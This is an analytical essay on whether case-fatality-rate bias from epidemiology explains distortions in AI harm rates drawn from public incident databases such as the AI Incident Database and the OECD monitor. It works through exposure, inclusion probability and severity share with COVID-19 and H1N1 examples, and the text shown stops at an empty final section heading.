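# Does Case Fatality Logic Explain the Bias in AI Harm Rates Drawn from Public Incident Databases?

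## What do AI incident databases count, and what does a harm rate need?

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Entries include self-driving car crashes, fake celebrity endorsements and court filings with invented citations, and most come from the news. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

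AI incident databases are lists of events that somebody noticed and wrote about. Readers often want to learn from them how dangerous AI is to use, which requires a rate, the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. Epidemiologists face a similar problem early in an outbreak, when they can divide deaths by the cases doctors have detected but not by all infections. The two fractions can differ greatly. Whether this comparison explains the bias in AI harm rates depends first on what the databases contain.

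### Incidents, hazards and reports

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Incidents are "alleged" because the editors record public claims without ruling on whether they are true. As a rough test of whether the AI system played a part, the editors ask whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system stopped the damage. It includes a case where a bank employee halts a transfer that a customer requested after being deceived by a cloned voice, but usually not one where a robot detects its own fault and shuts itself down.

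OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss that the OECD classes as a hazard can therefore be an incident in the other catalogue. The hazard category is also very wide. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry from early December 2026 for a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The entry is classed as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm.

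In the AI Incident Database, each news article is a report, and reports about the same event belong to one incident. Repeated failures of one system can also be grouped under one incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, because human editors could not keep up if every mistaken match by a facial recognition system needed its own record. As a result, entries differ greatly in how many people were harmed. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 victims. A self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and hurt nobody also counts as one incident.

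### How entries get in

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 and depends on submissions. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors seem to submit articles about mishaps after reading them, and some also run keyword searches. Editors then check each submission, attach it to an existing incident or open a new one, and write a short neutral description.

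The collection has grown quickly. It held more than 300 incidents in late 2022. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported over 750, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 in mid-2026. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, a good but inexact guide to the size because editors sometimes merge duplicate records and retire a number.

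The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models use summaries of the AI-related groups, about 1,000 a day, to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if those labels conflict with the group's label, the most common article label replaces it. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as country and severity. The OECD puts the output at around 10 entries a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The larger figure fits recent growth better. The total on the OECD page was about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September 2026 and about 19,565 when the newest was from 2 December, an increase of about 33 a day.

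Those totals mix incidents with hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues looked in mid-2026, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries recorded no harm. The totals also include duplicates, because the software gathers articles for four days after an event, and a story that resurfaces later, for instance because of a lawsuit, is likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

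### The counts that people quote

The most quoted annual figures appear in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly report of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Its annual count had stayed under 100 until 2022. For the OECD monitor, excluding hazards, the chapter reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month.

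The OECD's software logs almost as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database has for the whole of 2025, a gap of roughly eleven to one over a year. Both catalogues cover the same world, with the same amount of AI use and the same harms, so the gap must come from which events each one includes and how it divides them into entries.

People nevertheless cite counts like these as evidence about harm. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer over the past year, and cited AI Incident Database figures showing that reports rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024.

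The people who compile the figures are more careful. Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing as new entries arrive. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) listed 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, compared with 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and warned that clusters in the list do not measure how often harms occur. One of the 148 is a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. At least fifteen, about a tenth of the batch, come from Kosovo, where reports of faked election videos had led Atherton to search the local press for earlier incidents. The cluster reflects that search rather than an unusual amount of AI harm in Kosovo that spring.

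### From a count to a rate

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes a harm rate as a fraction. The numerator is the number of observed harms. The denominator is the number of opportunities for those harms to occur, which this field calls exposure, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made. Commercial aviation has both numbers. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Dividing by passenger miles makes this a measure of safety, because a raw count of deaths could also have fallen if people had stopped flying.

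Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that a raw incident count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often use leads to harm, and how readily harms get reported. The mixture can be written as a product:

C = E × h × a

Here C is the recorded count, the number of harms of a given kind in a database over some period. E is the exposure. The harm rate h is all harms of that kind, reported or not, divided by exposure, so E × h is the number of harms that happened. The inclusion probability a is the chance that a harm that happened ends up in the database. It covers every step from someone noticing the harm to an editor or software accepting the story.

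The equation holds by definition, provided that C counts distinct harms in the same unit as h. Raw database entries often don't meet this condition. Recording 20,000 victims as one entry makes the probability a look tiny, while recording one death as several entries inflates a and could even push it above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Take an invented chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In its first year people hold a million conversations with it, one in a thousand of them leads to harm, and one harm in a hundred reaches the database. The recorded count is 10. In the second year it is 20. Here are four second years that would all produce that number:

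| | Conversations (E) | Harms per 1,000 conversations (h) | Harms that happen (E × h) | Share recorded (a) | Recorded count (C) | Recorded per million conversations (C/E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 10 |
| More harm per use | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| Better reporting | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
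| A mixture | 2 million | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the count doubles even though the chatbot's rate of harm per conversation halves. The count would also double if use, harm per use and reporting each grew by only 26 percent, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2.

Something like this may have happened with real chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, went from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure therefore tripled while the harm rate fell from 60 to 33 percent. Their search of the AI Incident Database, meanwhile, found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. For a sixfold rise in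 the count to fit with those estimates, the inclusion probability must have gone up about 3.6 times, from roughly one in 1.2 million to one in 330,000. (Only six of the twelve were individual cases. Counting just those, the factor is 1.8.)

These inputs are rough because the team applied OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Their uncertainty calculation gave only 59 percent weight to the reading that use rose while harm per use fell, and 10 percent to the reading that both rose, with the rest undecided. Still, someone who saw only the jump from two to twelve would probably have got the direction of the change in h wrong.

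### The missing denominator

Neither database contains an exposure figure, such as the number of people who used a system in a given year or the number of uses that went well. An entry in the AI Incident Database has fields for what happened and when, which system was involved, who built it, who deployed it, and who was harmed. The OECD's software adds details such as country, industry and severity.

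Anyone who wants a rate must therefore take a denominator from another source or divide by the database's own total. The OECD does the first on its monitor's front page, where it reports that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That may well be true, but the share can fall simply because newspapers run more stories about other AI topics, such as share prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the second method, sorting the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the coverage. Likewise, 27 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer batch, or 18 percent, concern scams and impersonation. That percentage describes the makeup of the batch rather than anyone's chance of falling for a scam, and it would shrink if an editor spent a month adding robotaxi incidents.

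For self-driving cars the problem is much milder, as Santoro points out, because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars have driven. In most other fields no one publishes the exposure, and people may not agree on how to measure it.

A good exposure figure would not be enough to give the harm rate either. Dividing the count by E leaves h × a, the recorded rate, which is the harm rate multiplied by an unknown fraction. In the invented example, the recorded rate doubled in the year when only reporting had improved, and it stayed flat in the year when the chatbot became twice as safe. The inclusion probability is also unlikely to be the same for a death as for a minor loss, so the recorded harms may not resemble the rest. The case fatality rate has epidemiology's best-known denominator problem, which also arises from undetected events. The open question is whether that problem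 explains the bias in AI harm rates or only resembles it.

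## Why does a case fatality rate differ from an infection fatality rate?

The infection fatality rate (IFR) is the number of people a disease kills divided by the number it infects, including those who never see a doctor. The case fatality rate (CFR) is deaths divided by cases, meaning infections that health authorities have detected, usually with a laboratory test. People who ask how deadly a new disease is generally want the IFR, but early in an outbreak only the CFR is available. (Neither is strictly a rate, since neither has a unit of time in it, and many epidemiologists write "ratio" or "risk" instead.)

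The World Health Organization's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) reported national CFRs from under 0.1 percent to over 25 percent, while the first antibody surveys put the IFR at about 0.5 to 1 percent. The possible reasons WHO gives for this spread include older patients and poorer care, but also differences in who got tested and what counted as a case. A new case definition can change the figures within a day. *On Identifying and Mitigating Bias* (2020), by Angelopoulos, Pathak and colleagues, notes that China's cases rose by 600 percent on 12 February 2020, when the country started to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms alone.

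Epidemiologists use two versions of the CFR:

Crude CFR = deaths / all confirmed cases

Resolved-case CFR = deaths / (deaths + recoveries)

The crude CFR counts people who are still ill as survivors, which makes it too low while an outbreak is growing. The resolved-case version leaves those people out, but it tends to be too high early on because deaths are usually recorded sooner than recoveries. According to *A novel cohort analysis approach to determining the case fatality rate*, the two versions give the same value once the outbreak is over and every patient has either died or recovered. Even then, neither gives the IFR, because both leave out undetected infections.

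### How uneven detection raises the CFR

People with severe symptoms are more likely to go to hospital, get tested and be counted as cases. This is severity-dependent detection. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) calls it "preferential ascertainment".

Its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose N people catch a disease and a fraction p of them die, so that p is the IFR. Let d1 be the chance that the authorities detect an infection that ends in death, and d0 the chance that they detect one the patient survives. These are inclusion probabilities, like a in the formula for incident counts, but with one value for each outcome. Once all the outcomes are known, the case list holds d1 × p × N deaths and d0 × (1 − p) × N survivors. Dividing the deaths by the whole list cancels N:

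CFR = d1·p / (d1·p + d0·(1 − p))

Take an invented epidemic with 100,000 infections and 500 deaths, an IFR of 0.5 percent. If the authorities detect 90 percent of the fatal infections and 10 percent of the others, their list has 450 deaths and 9,950 survivors. The CFR is 450 / 10,400, or 4.3 percent, almost nine times the true figure. Here is the same epidemic under other levels of detection:

| Fatal infections detected (d1) | Survived infections detected (d0) | Deaths on the list | Survivors on the list | CFR |
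|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 450 | 9,950 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 30% | 450 | 29,850 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 25 | 9,950 | 0.25% |

In the second row the authorities have started to test more people with mild symptoms, so the CFR falls by about two thirds even though the disease is just as dangerous. In the third and fourth rows they detect fatal and survived infections at the same low rate, and the CFR is correct. Even a list that misses 99 percent of infections gives the right answer on average, although chance could easily move an estimate based on only five deaths. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in general that, with no delays and a large enough sample, the crude ratio equals the true fatality rate if and only if fatal and survived infections have the same chance of detection. In the last row the authorities miss deaths more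 often than recoveries, so the CFR understates the fatality rate instead of overstating it.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning deaths divided by survivors:

CFR / (1 − CFR) = (d1 / d0) × p / (1 − p)

The two detection probabilities affect the CFR only through their ratio. When deaths are rare, the CFR is roughly that ratio times the IFR. In the first row, this approximation gives 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 percent, close to the exact 4.3 percent.

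The same list also makes the disease look less common than it is. If the 100,000 infections happened in a city of a million people, one resident in ten caught the disease, but only about one in a hundred is on the list. The recorded death rate is also a little too low, at 450 per million residents instead of 500. Incomplete detection therefore overstates the danger per case and understates it per resident, and the two errors can be quite different in size.

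COVID-19 estimates followed this pattern in early 2020. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the studies available by early March. The estimated share of people who died was 8 to 28 percent in studies of hospital patients only, 2 to 8 percent for all reported cases, and 0.2 to 1.6 percent for all infections. From its own data on cases outside mainland China, the paper estimated a CFR of 1.1 percent for people who had travelled to China and 3.6 percent for those who had not. Many countries were testing the travellers even for mild symptoms, but detection probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the travellers may also have been younger.

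### How delay pushes the other way

People who die of an infection usually die weeks after becoming cases. The crude CFR therefore divides deaths among people who fell ill earlier by a case count that also includes everyone who has fallen ill since. If cases are growing fast, most of the people counted fell ill recently.

Lipsitch and colleagues give an example in which deaths reach the records three weeks after the corresponding cases, and cases double every two weeks. Write C(w) for all the cases reported by week w, D(w) for the deaths reported by then, and f for the share of confirmed cases that will eventually end in death. The deaths reported so far come from cases that were already on the list three weeks ago:

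D(w) = f × C(w − 3)

Over three weeks the list doubles one and a half times, so C(w − 3) is C(w) divided by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. The crude CFR, D(w) / C(w), is therefore about f / 2.8. With a lag of L weeks and a doubling time of T weeks, the crude figure is too low by a factor of 2^(L/T). This is an approximation because real delays vary from patient to patient. The error shrinks as growth slows and disappears once the last patients have recovered or died.

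In the invented epidemic, the two errors can nearly cancel. Uneven detection raised an IFR of 0.5 percent to a CFR of 4.3 percent, and a delay factor of 2.8 would lower that to 1.5 percent. If cases doubled every week instead, the factor would be 2^3, or 8, and the crude CFR would be 0.54 percent, almost exactly the IFR. An analyst who then corrected only for the delay would raise the estimate to 4.3 percent.

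Early estimates from China also rose after adjustment for delay. Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues (2020) reported in *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* that the adjustment raised Hubei province's mid-February CFR from 2.5 percent to 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 11 to 81 percent. In *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020*, Mizumoto and Chowell (2020) calculated a crude CFR of 4.2 percent for the city of Wuhan, from 820 deaths among 19,559 cases, and an adjusted CFR of 12.2 percent. Both adjusted figures are reasonable estimates of the share of confirmed patients at the centre of the outbreak who would die, but they were further from the IFR than the crude figures. Mizumoto and Chowell acknowledged that undetected mild infections might be inflating their result, and recommended antibody surveys.

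Correcting for delay means counting each day's cases only to the extent that they have had time to end in death:

f = D / Σ c(t)·P(t)

Here D is the total number of deaths so far, c(t) the number of cases reported t days ago, and P(t) the share of eventual deaths that happen within t days of the report. Analysts can take P(t) from an earlier outbreak or from patients whose dates of report and death they know. Farooq, Sjödin and colleagues (2025) estimate f and the delays together in *Improving case fatality ratio estimates in ongoing pandemics*, by finding the values that best reproduce the daily counts of cases and deaths.

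The resolved-case CFR, which divides deaths by deaths plus recoveries, is a cruder way of dealing with the same delay. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*, used it for hospital patients in Wuhan on 21 January 2020, when the city had reported four deaths and 25 recoveries. The result was 14 percent, with a confidence interval from 3.9 to 32 percent. They warned that this would be too high if reports of deaths kept arriving without matching reports of recoveries.

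Recoveries lagged behind deaths. Verity and colleagues estimated that death came on average 17.8 days after the first symptoms, and discharge from hospital 24.7 days after. At the growth rate they used for the early epidemic, cases doubled about every five days. If everyone took exactly the average time, the gap of about a week would make the ratio of deaths to recoveries about 2.6 times too high.

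Poor records made this worse. On 18 April 2020, the worldwide crude CFR was 6.9 percent, while the version based only on resolved cases was 20.7 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to missing recoveries, particularly in the United States, which had recorded about 40,000 deaths and only 70,000 recoveries, compared with 20,000 deaths and 80,000 recoveries in Spain. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom did not report recoveries at all, according to *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing*. Treating their missing recoveries as zero would give a resolved-case fatality rate of 100 percent.

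### What it took to find the missing infections

Dates and daily counts are often enough to correct for delay, and a case list may contain both. Missed infections are harder to correct for, because a list of detected people doesn't show how many others were infected. Lipsitch and colleagues reviewed the methods epidemiologists had proposed for correcting uneven detection and found that every one needed an additional source of data, such as a survey or a group of people whom doctors tested for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

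Between 29 and 31 January 2020, Japan flew 565 of its citizens out of Wuhan and tested all of them, with or without symptoms. In *The Rate of Underascertainment of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Infection* (2020), Nishiura, Kobayashi and colleagues report that eight had the virus, five of them without symptoms. From this they estimated that China had detected 9.2 percent of the infections in Wuhan (confidence interval 5 to 20 percent). Multiplying a CFR of 3 to 6 percent by this share gives an IFR of 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

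The 9.2 percent figure seems to be wrong. The calculation multiplies Wuhan's total of 1,905 confirmed cases by the 7.5 days during which the team assumed a test could detect the virus, but it should use the number of new cases per day. If 1.4 percent of Wuhan's 11 million residents had the virus, the same share as among the evacuees, about 156,000 people would have been infected at once, and the confirmed cases would be closer to 1 percent of infections than to 9 percent.

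The evacuee data had other weaknesses. Repeat tests during quarantine raised the number found infected from eight to 13. When Kobayashi and colleagues varied their assumptions about how reliably and for how long the test detects the virus, their IFR estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.27 percent. Multiplying the CFR by the share of infections detected also assumes that the authorities counted every death, so any missed deaths would make these estimates too low. The evacuees were also not a random sample of the city, and Mizumoto, Kagaya and Chowell (2020), in *Early epidemiological assessment of the transmission potential and virulence of coronavirus disease*, thought they might have had a lower risk of infection than local residents. Still, testing everyone on a plane had shown that infections without symptoms were common, which Wuhan's hospital records could not have done.

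Verity and colleagues combined several sources. They used Chinese cases and deaths up to 11 February 2020 and worked from the crude CFR towards an IFR:

| Step | Main additional information | Estimated fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths / laboratory-confirmed cases | None | 2.29% |
| Allow for delay | Dates of symptoms and death for individual patients | 3.67% |
| Allow for missed cases and for age | Age structure of the population | 1.38% |
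| Count all infections | Tests on 689 people evacuated from Wuhan | 0.66% |

For the third step, the team assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus. People in their fifties outside Wuhan had the most detected cases relative to their population, so the team treated detection in that group as complete and counted any shortfall in other groups as missed cases. They added a correction for Wuhan, where hospitals were overwhelmed. The last step uses only six infections among the 689 evacuees, so the final estimate has a wide range, from 0.39 to 1.33 percent.

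The team checked the result against the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship where doctors eventually tested all 3,711 people aboard. Because the passengers were old, the model predicted that 2.8 percent of those infected would have died by 25 March. Ten of the 712 infected people had died by then, or 1.4 percent. The team suggests that some mild infections among evacuated passengers may have gone uncounted, or that the passengers had unusually good care. They also say their estimates would be too high if many cases had gone undetected among people in their fifties.

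Antibody surveys gave much more reliable denominators. An infection usually leaves antibodies in the blood, so testing a random sample of the population also finds people who were never ill enough to seek a test. In Spain's national survey, 5.2 percent of participants had antibodies, according to *Retrospective methodology to estimate daily infections from deaths (REMEDID) in COVID-19*. In *Infection fatality risk for SARS-CoV-2 in community dwelling population of Spain*, Pastor-Barriuso, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues (2020) estimated about 2.3 million infections outside institutions. They divided 19,228 confirmed deaths by this figure and got an IFR of 0.8 percent. Using 24,778 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, they got 1.1 percent.

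These figures allow a rough estimate of d1 and d0 for a real epidemic. Spain had 252,283 confirmed cases by 22 May 2020, according to *A statistical model for early estimation of the prevalence and severity*. If all the excess deaths were due to COVID-19, the official count included about 78 percent of fatal infections. It included only about 10 percent of the infections that people survived. These rates are close to the 90 and 10 percent in the invented example. Dividing the confirmed deaths by the confirmed cases gives a CFR of 7.6 percent. The comparison is approximate because the case count covered the whole country, while the study excluded people living in institutions.

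Antibody surveys did not produce a single IFR. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, collected 61 antibody studies and found a median of 0.27 percent across 51 locations, with individual estimates from zero to 1.63 percent. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 deaths* reports an IFR of 1.15 percent in high-income countries and 0.23 percent in low-income ones, based on a stricter selection of ten surveys from 175 studies. Part of the variation reflects real differences in risk between populations. In the Imperial estimates, the risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age, so a country with a young population should have a lower IFR even if its data are perfect.

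The 2009 influenza pandemic had shown the same problem a decade earlier. *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* reports that CFR estimates differed between countries by a factor of ten to a hundred. It puts Mexico's at 2 percent of confirmed cases and attributes this high figure mainly to surveillance that picked up severe cases. In Argentina, where 18 percent of hospitalised patients died in June 2009, the epidemic seemed unusually dangerous. According to *Mortality, Severe Acute Respiratory Infection, and Influenza-Like Illness Associated with Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09*, a later review suggested that this was because doctors had tested and reported the most severe patients first.

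Estimates from Greece during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic show how much the denominator alone could change a fatality rate. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* gives a CFR of 0.82 percent among laboratory-confirmed cases, or 820 deaths per 100,000. *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)*, which used household surveys as well as official surveillance, estimates 17.5 deaths per 100,000 people with symptoms and 6.3 per 100,000 infections. The rate among confirmed cases is 130 times the rate among infections.

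New York City used telephone surveys to get a usable denominator for its influenza fatality rate. *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness* (Hadler, Konty and colleagues, 2010) describes two surveys in May and June 2009, each of about 1,000 households, in which interviewers asked whether anyone at home had recently had a fever with a cough or sore throat. This method misses infections without symptoms and counts some other illnesses, but it includes sick people who never called a doctor.

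Health authorities can also change how they find cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend tracing everyone who has been near a known patient and testing them all after one incubation period, whether or not they feel ill. If willingness to take the test doesn't depend on how severe the infection is, then d1 equals d0, and dividing deaths by detected infections gives the right rate even though many infections elsewhere remain undetected. But deaths are rare. At an IFR of 0.5 percent, researchers would have to find about 200 infections for each expected death, and several thousand for a reasonably precise estimate.

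## What in AI reporting corresponds to an infection, a case and a death?

To apply the CFR formula to AI incidents, an analyst has to decide what counts as an infection, a case and a death. The case is the easiest to define, because a database entry records a detected event, much as a positive test does. An infection could be any use of an AI system, any faulty output or any harm. That choice determines which AI figure has the same bias as the CFR.

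### Uses, faulty outputs and harms

Using an AI system is more like living in a city during an epidemic than like being infected, because harm is possible but unlikely. If we still count each use as an infection and each severe harm as a death, the IFR is severe harms divided by uses, which is close to what people mean when they ask how dangerous a system is. A list of COVID-19 cases includes patients who recovered, whom the CFR needs in its denominator, but an incident database has no entries for uses that went well.

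Uses are also hard to count. Santoro gives three possible units for AI in a hospital: each output of a model, each decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which AI is active. If 1,000 encounters involve 5,000 such decisions and 300,000 outputs, and ten patients come to harm, the rate is one in 100 encounters, one in 500 decisions or one in 30,000 outputs. For deepfakes, there is no count of uses. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used the number of GitHub stars that eight open-source deepfake projects had received, giving older stars less weight. Stars may reflect interest in the software but not how much it is used, because one person can make thousands of fakes.

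A faulty output looks like a better match for an infection, since many infections cause no symptoms and many mistakes do no harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure leads to harm. An incident database can't provide the second probability, because its editors leave out most harmless failures on purpose. Under the rules of Atherton and McGregor, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error and not an incident. An invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft stays out, while one that reaches a court goes in. In the CFR formula, this sets d0, the chance of detecting an infection that the patient survives, to zero:

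CFR = d1·p / (d1·p + 0) = 100%

The calculated rate is 100 percent whether one error in ten causes harm or one in a million, although the databases include some near harms, which would lower the figure a little. Mengesha and colleagues studied a real example, chatbot conversations about suicide. Both of the matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 were suicides, so if every bad response counts as an infection, the CFR is 100 percent. The true proportion must be far lower, because the estimated number of bad responses that year was in the millions and the United States has far fewer suicides than that.

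Researchers need other data to find out how often failures cause harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests tests with known error rates, or logs of failures caught before they had any effect. Airlines have a mature system for reporting such failures confidentially, but most users of AI don't.

Many AI harms also involve no faulty output. A cloned voice in a scam may work exactly as its developer intended. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compiled 9,001 incidents by merging records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, a public catalogue of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Malicious use accounted for 43 percent of the incidents.

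The remaining option is to treat every harm as an infection and every severe harm as a death. The IFR corresponds to the share of all harms that are severe, and the CFR corresponds to the severity share, which is the same fraction among recorded incidents. This works much better because minor harms, like mild infections, have some chance of being detected. Atherton and McGregor count a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation as incidents. They exclude what they call ordinary friction, such as a chatbot being offline for an hour, so the comparison covers only harms more serious than that.

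According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that, among other things, "becomes public". Taken literally, this definition rules out undetected incidents and removes the distinction between CFR and IFR. An analyst therefore has to define harm without reference to publicity before asking how much of it the database contains. Some harms would be hard to count even with perfect reporting, because they never take the form of an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces anything a journalist could report on a particular day.

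### What counts as severe

Death is a convenient endpoint for epidemiologists because doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, even when they disagree about the cause. An analyst of AI incidents could also count only deaths, and for self-driving cars this makes sense. But that count would miss most scams, wrongful arrests and privacy violations, so the counterpart of death usually has to be a point on a severity scale.

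The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, distinguishing ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's severity ratings, from 0 to 5, for 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5. The severity share for financial harm is therefore 0.7 percent if only a 5 counts as severe, but could be as high as 22 percent if any rating above 1 counts. Many of the 1,166 incidents probably had little to do with money, and excluding those would raise both figures. A severity share therefore means little unless the report also gives the type of harm, the cut-off and the rule for which incidents belong in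 the denominator.

Raters also disagree, even when they have the same information. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the same reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for all ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small, and the reviewers later settled their differences by discussion. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, also found it hard to judge severity from what the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC record.

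### Severity share and recorded rate

With harms as infections, the CFR formula carries over directly. Let s be the true share of harms that are severe, a1 the inclusion probability of a severe harm and a0 that of a minor one:

Severity share = a1·s / (a1·s + a0·(1 − s))

Detection affects both the numerator and the denominator so, as with the CFR, only the ratio of a1 to a0 matters.

The recorded rate divides the same incidents by exposure. It is still the harm rate h multiplied by the inclusion probability, which is now an average over severe and minor harms:

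Recorded rate = h × (a1·s + a0·(1 − s))

Exposure doesn't depend on how many harms the database contains, so incomplete detection lowers the numerator of the harm rate without changing the denominator. If severe and minor harms are equally likely to be recorded, a database that includes one in every thousand harms gives the right proportion of severe harms, on average, but a harm rate a thousand times too low.

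Here is an invented AI system with 10 million uses and 1,000 harms, ten of them severe. The database includes half of the severe harms and 1 percent of the minor ones:

| | All harms | Recorded harms | Error in the recorded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | 10 | 5 | |
| Minor harms | 990 | 9.9 | |
| Total | 1,000 | 14.9 | |
| Severity share | 1% | 34% | 34 times too high |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 1.5 | 67 times too low |
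| Severe harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times too low |

The database misses minor harms, so its 15 or so incidents give a severity share that is too high, at about a third, and a recorded rate that wrongly makes harm of any kind look very rare. The rate of severe harm is the most accurate of the three figures because it doesn't depend on the missing minor harms.

With so few recorded incidents, disagreement over severity also matters. If reviewers moved two incidents from severe to minor, the share rated severe would fall from 34 to 20 percent. Moving two from minor to severe would raise it to 47 percent.

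Each of these figures has a counterpart in an epidemic:

| Epidemic | AI |
|---|---|
| IFR: deaths / all infections | True severity share: severe harms / all harms |
| CFR: recorded deaths / detected cases | Severity share: recorded severe harms / recorded incidents |
| Infections / residents | Harm rate: harms / uses |
| Detected cases / residents | Recorded rate: recorded incidents / uses |
| Recorded deaths / residents | Recorded severe harms / uses |

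The recorded rate therefore corresponds to the number of confirmed cases per resident, not to the CFR, and it is too low because many harms go undetected. It would be too low even if severe harms were no more likely to be detected than mild ones, though that difference does affect the size of the error. Abraham and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. The harm rate describes likelihood and the severity share describes severity, so an argument about the CFR applies only to severity.

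Missing harms can only lower the recorded rate. They usually raise the severity share, but could lower it if severe harms were easier to hide. For example, if companies paid the families of people who died to keep quiet, while users complained openly about small losses, a1 would be smaller than a0 and the recorded incidents would look milder than harms in general.

Better reporting raises the recorded rate and lowers the severity share, even if the system and its harms stay the same. If the invented database started to include 10 percent of minor harms, it would have 104 incidents instead of 15. The recorded rate would rise sevenfold, which would look like a growing danger, while the severity share would fall from 34 to 5 percent, which would look like a large improvement in safety.

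### Allegations, lawsuits and settlements

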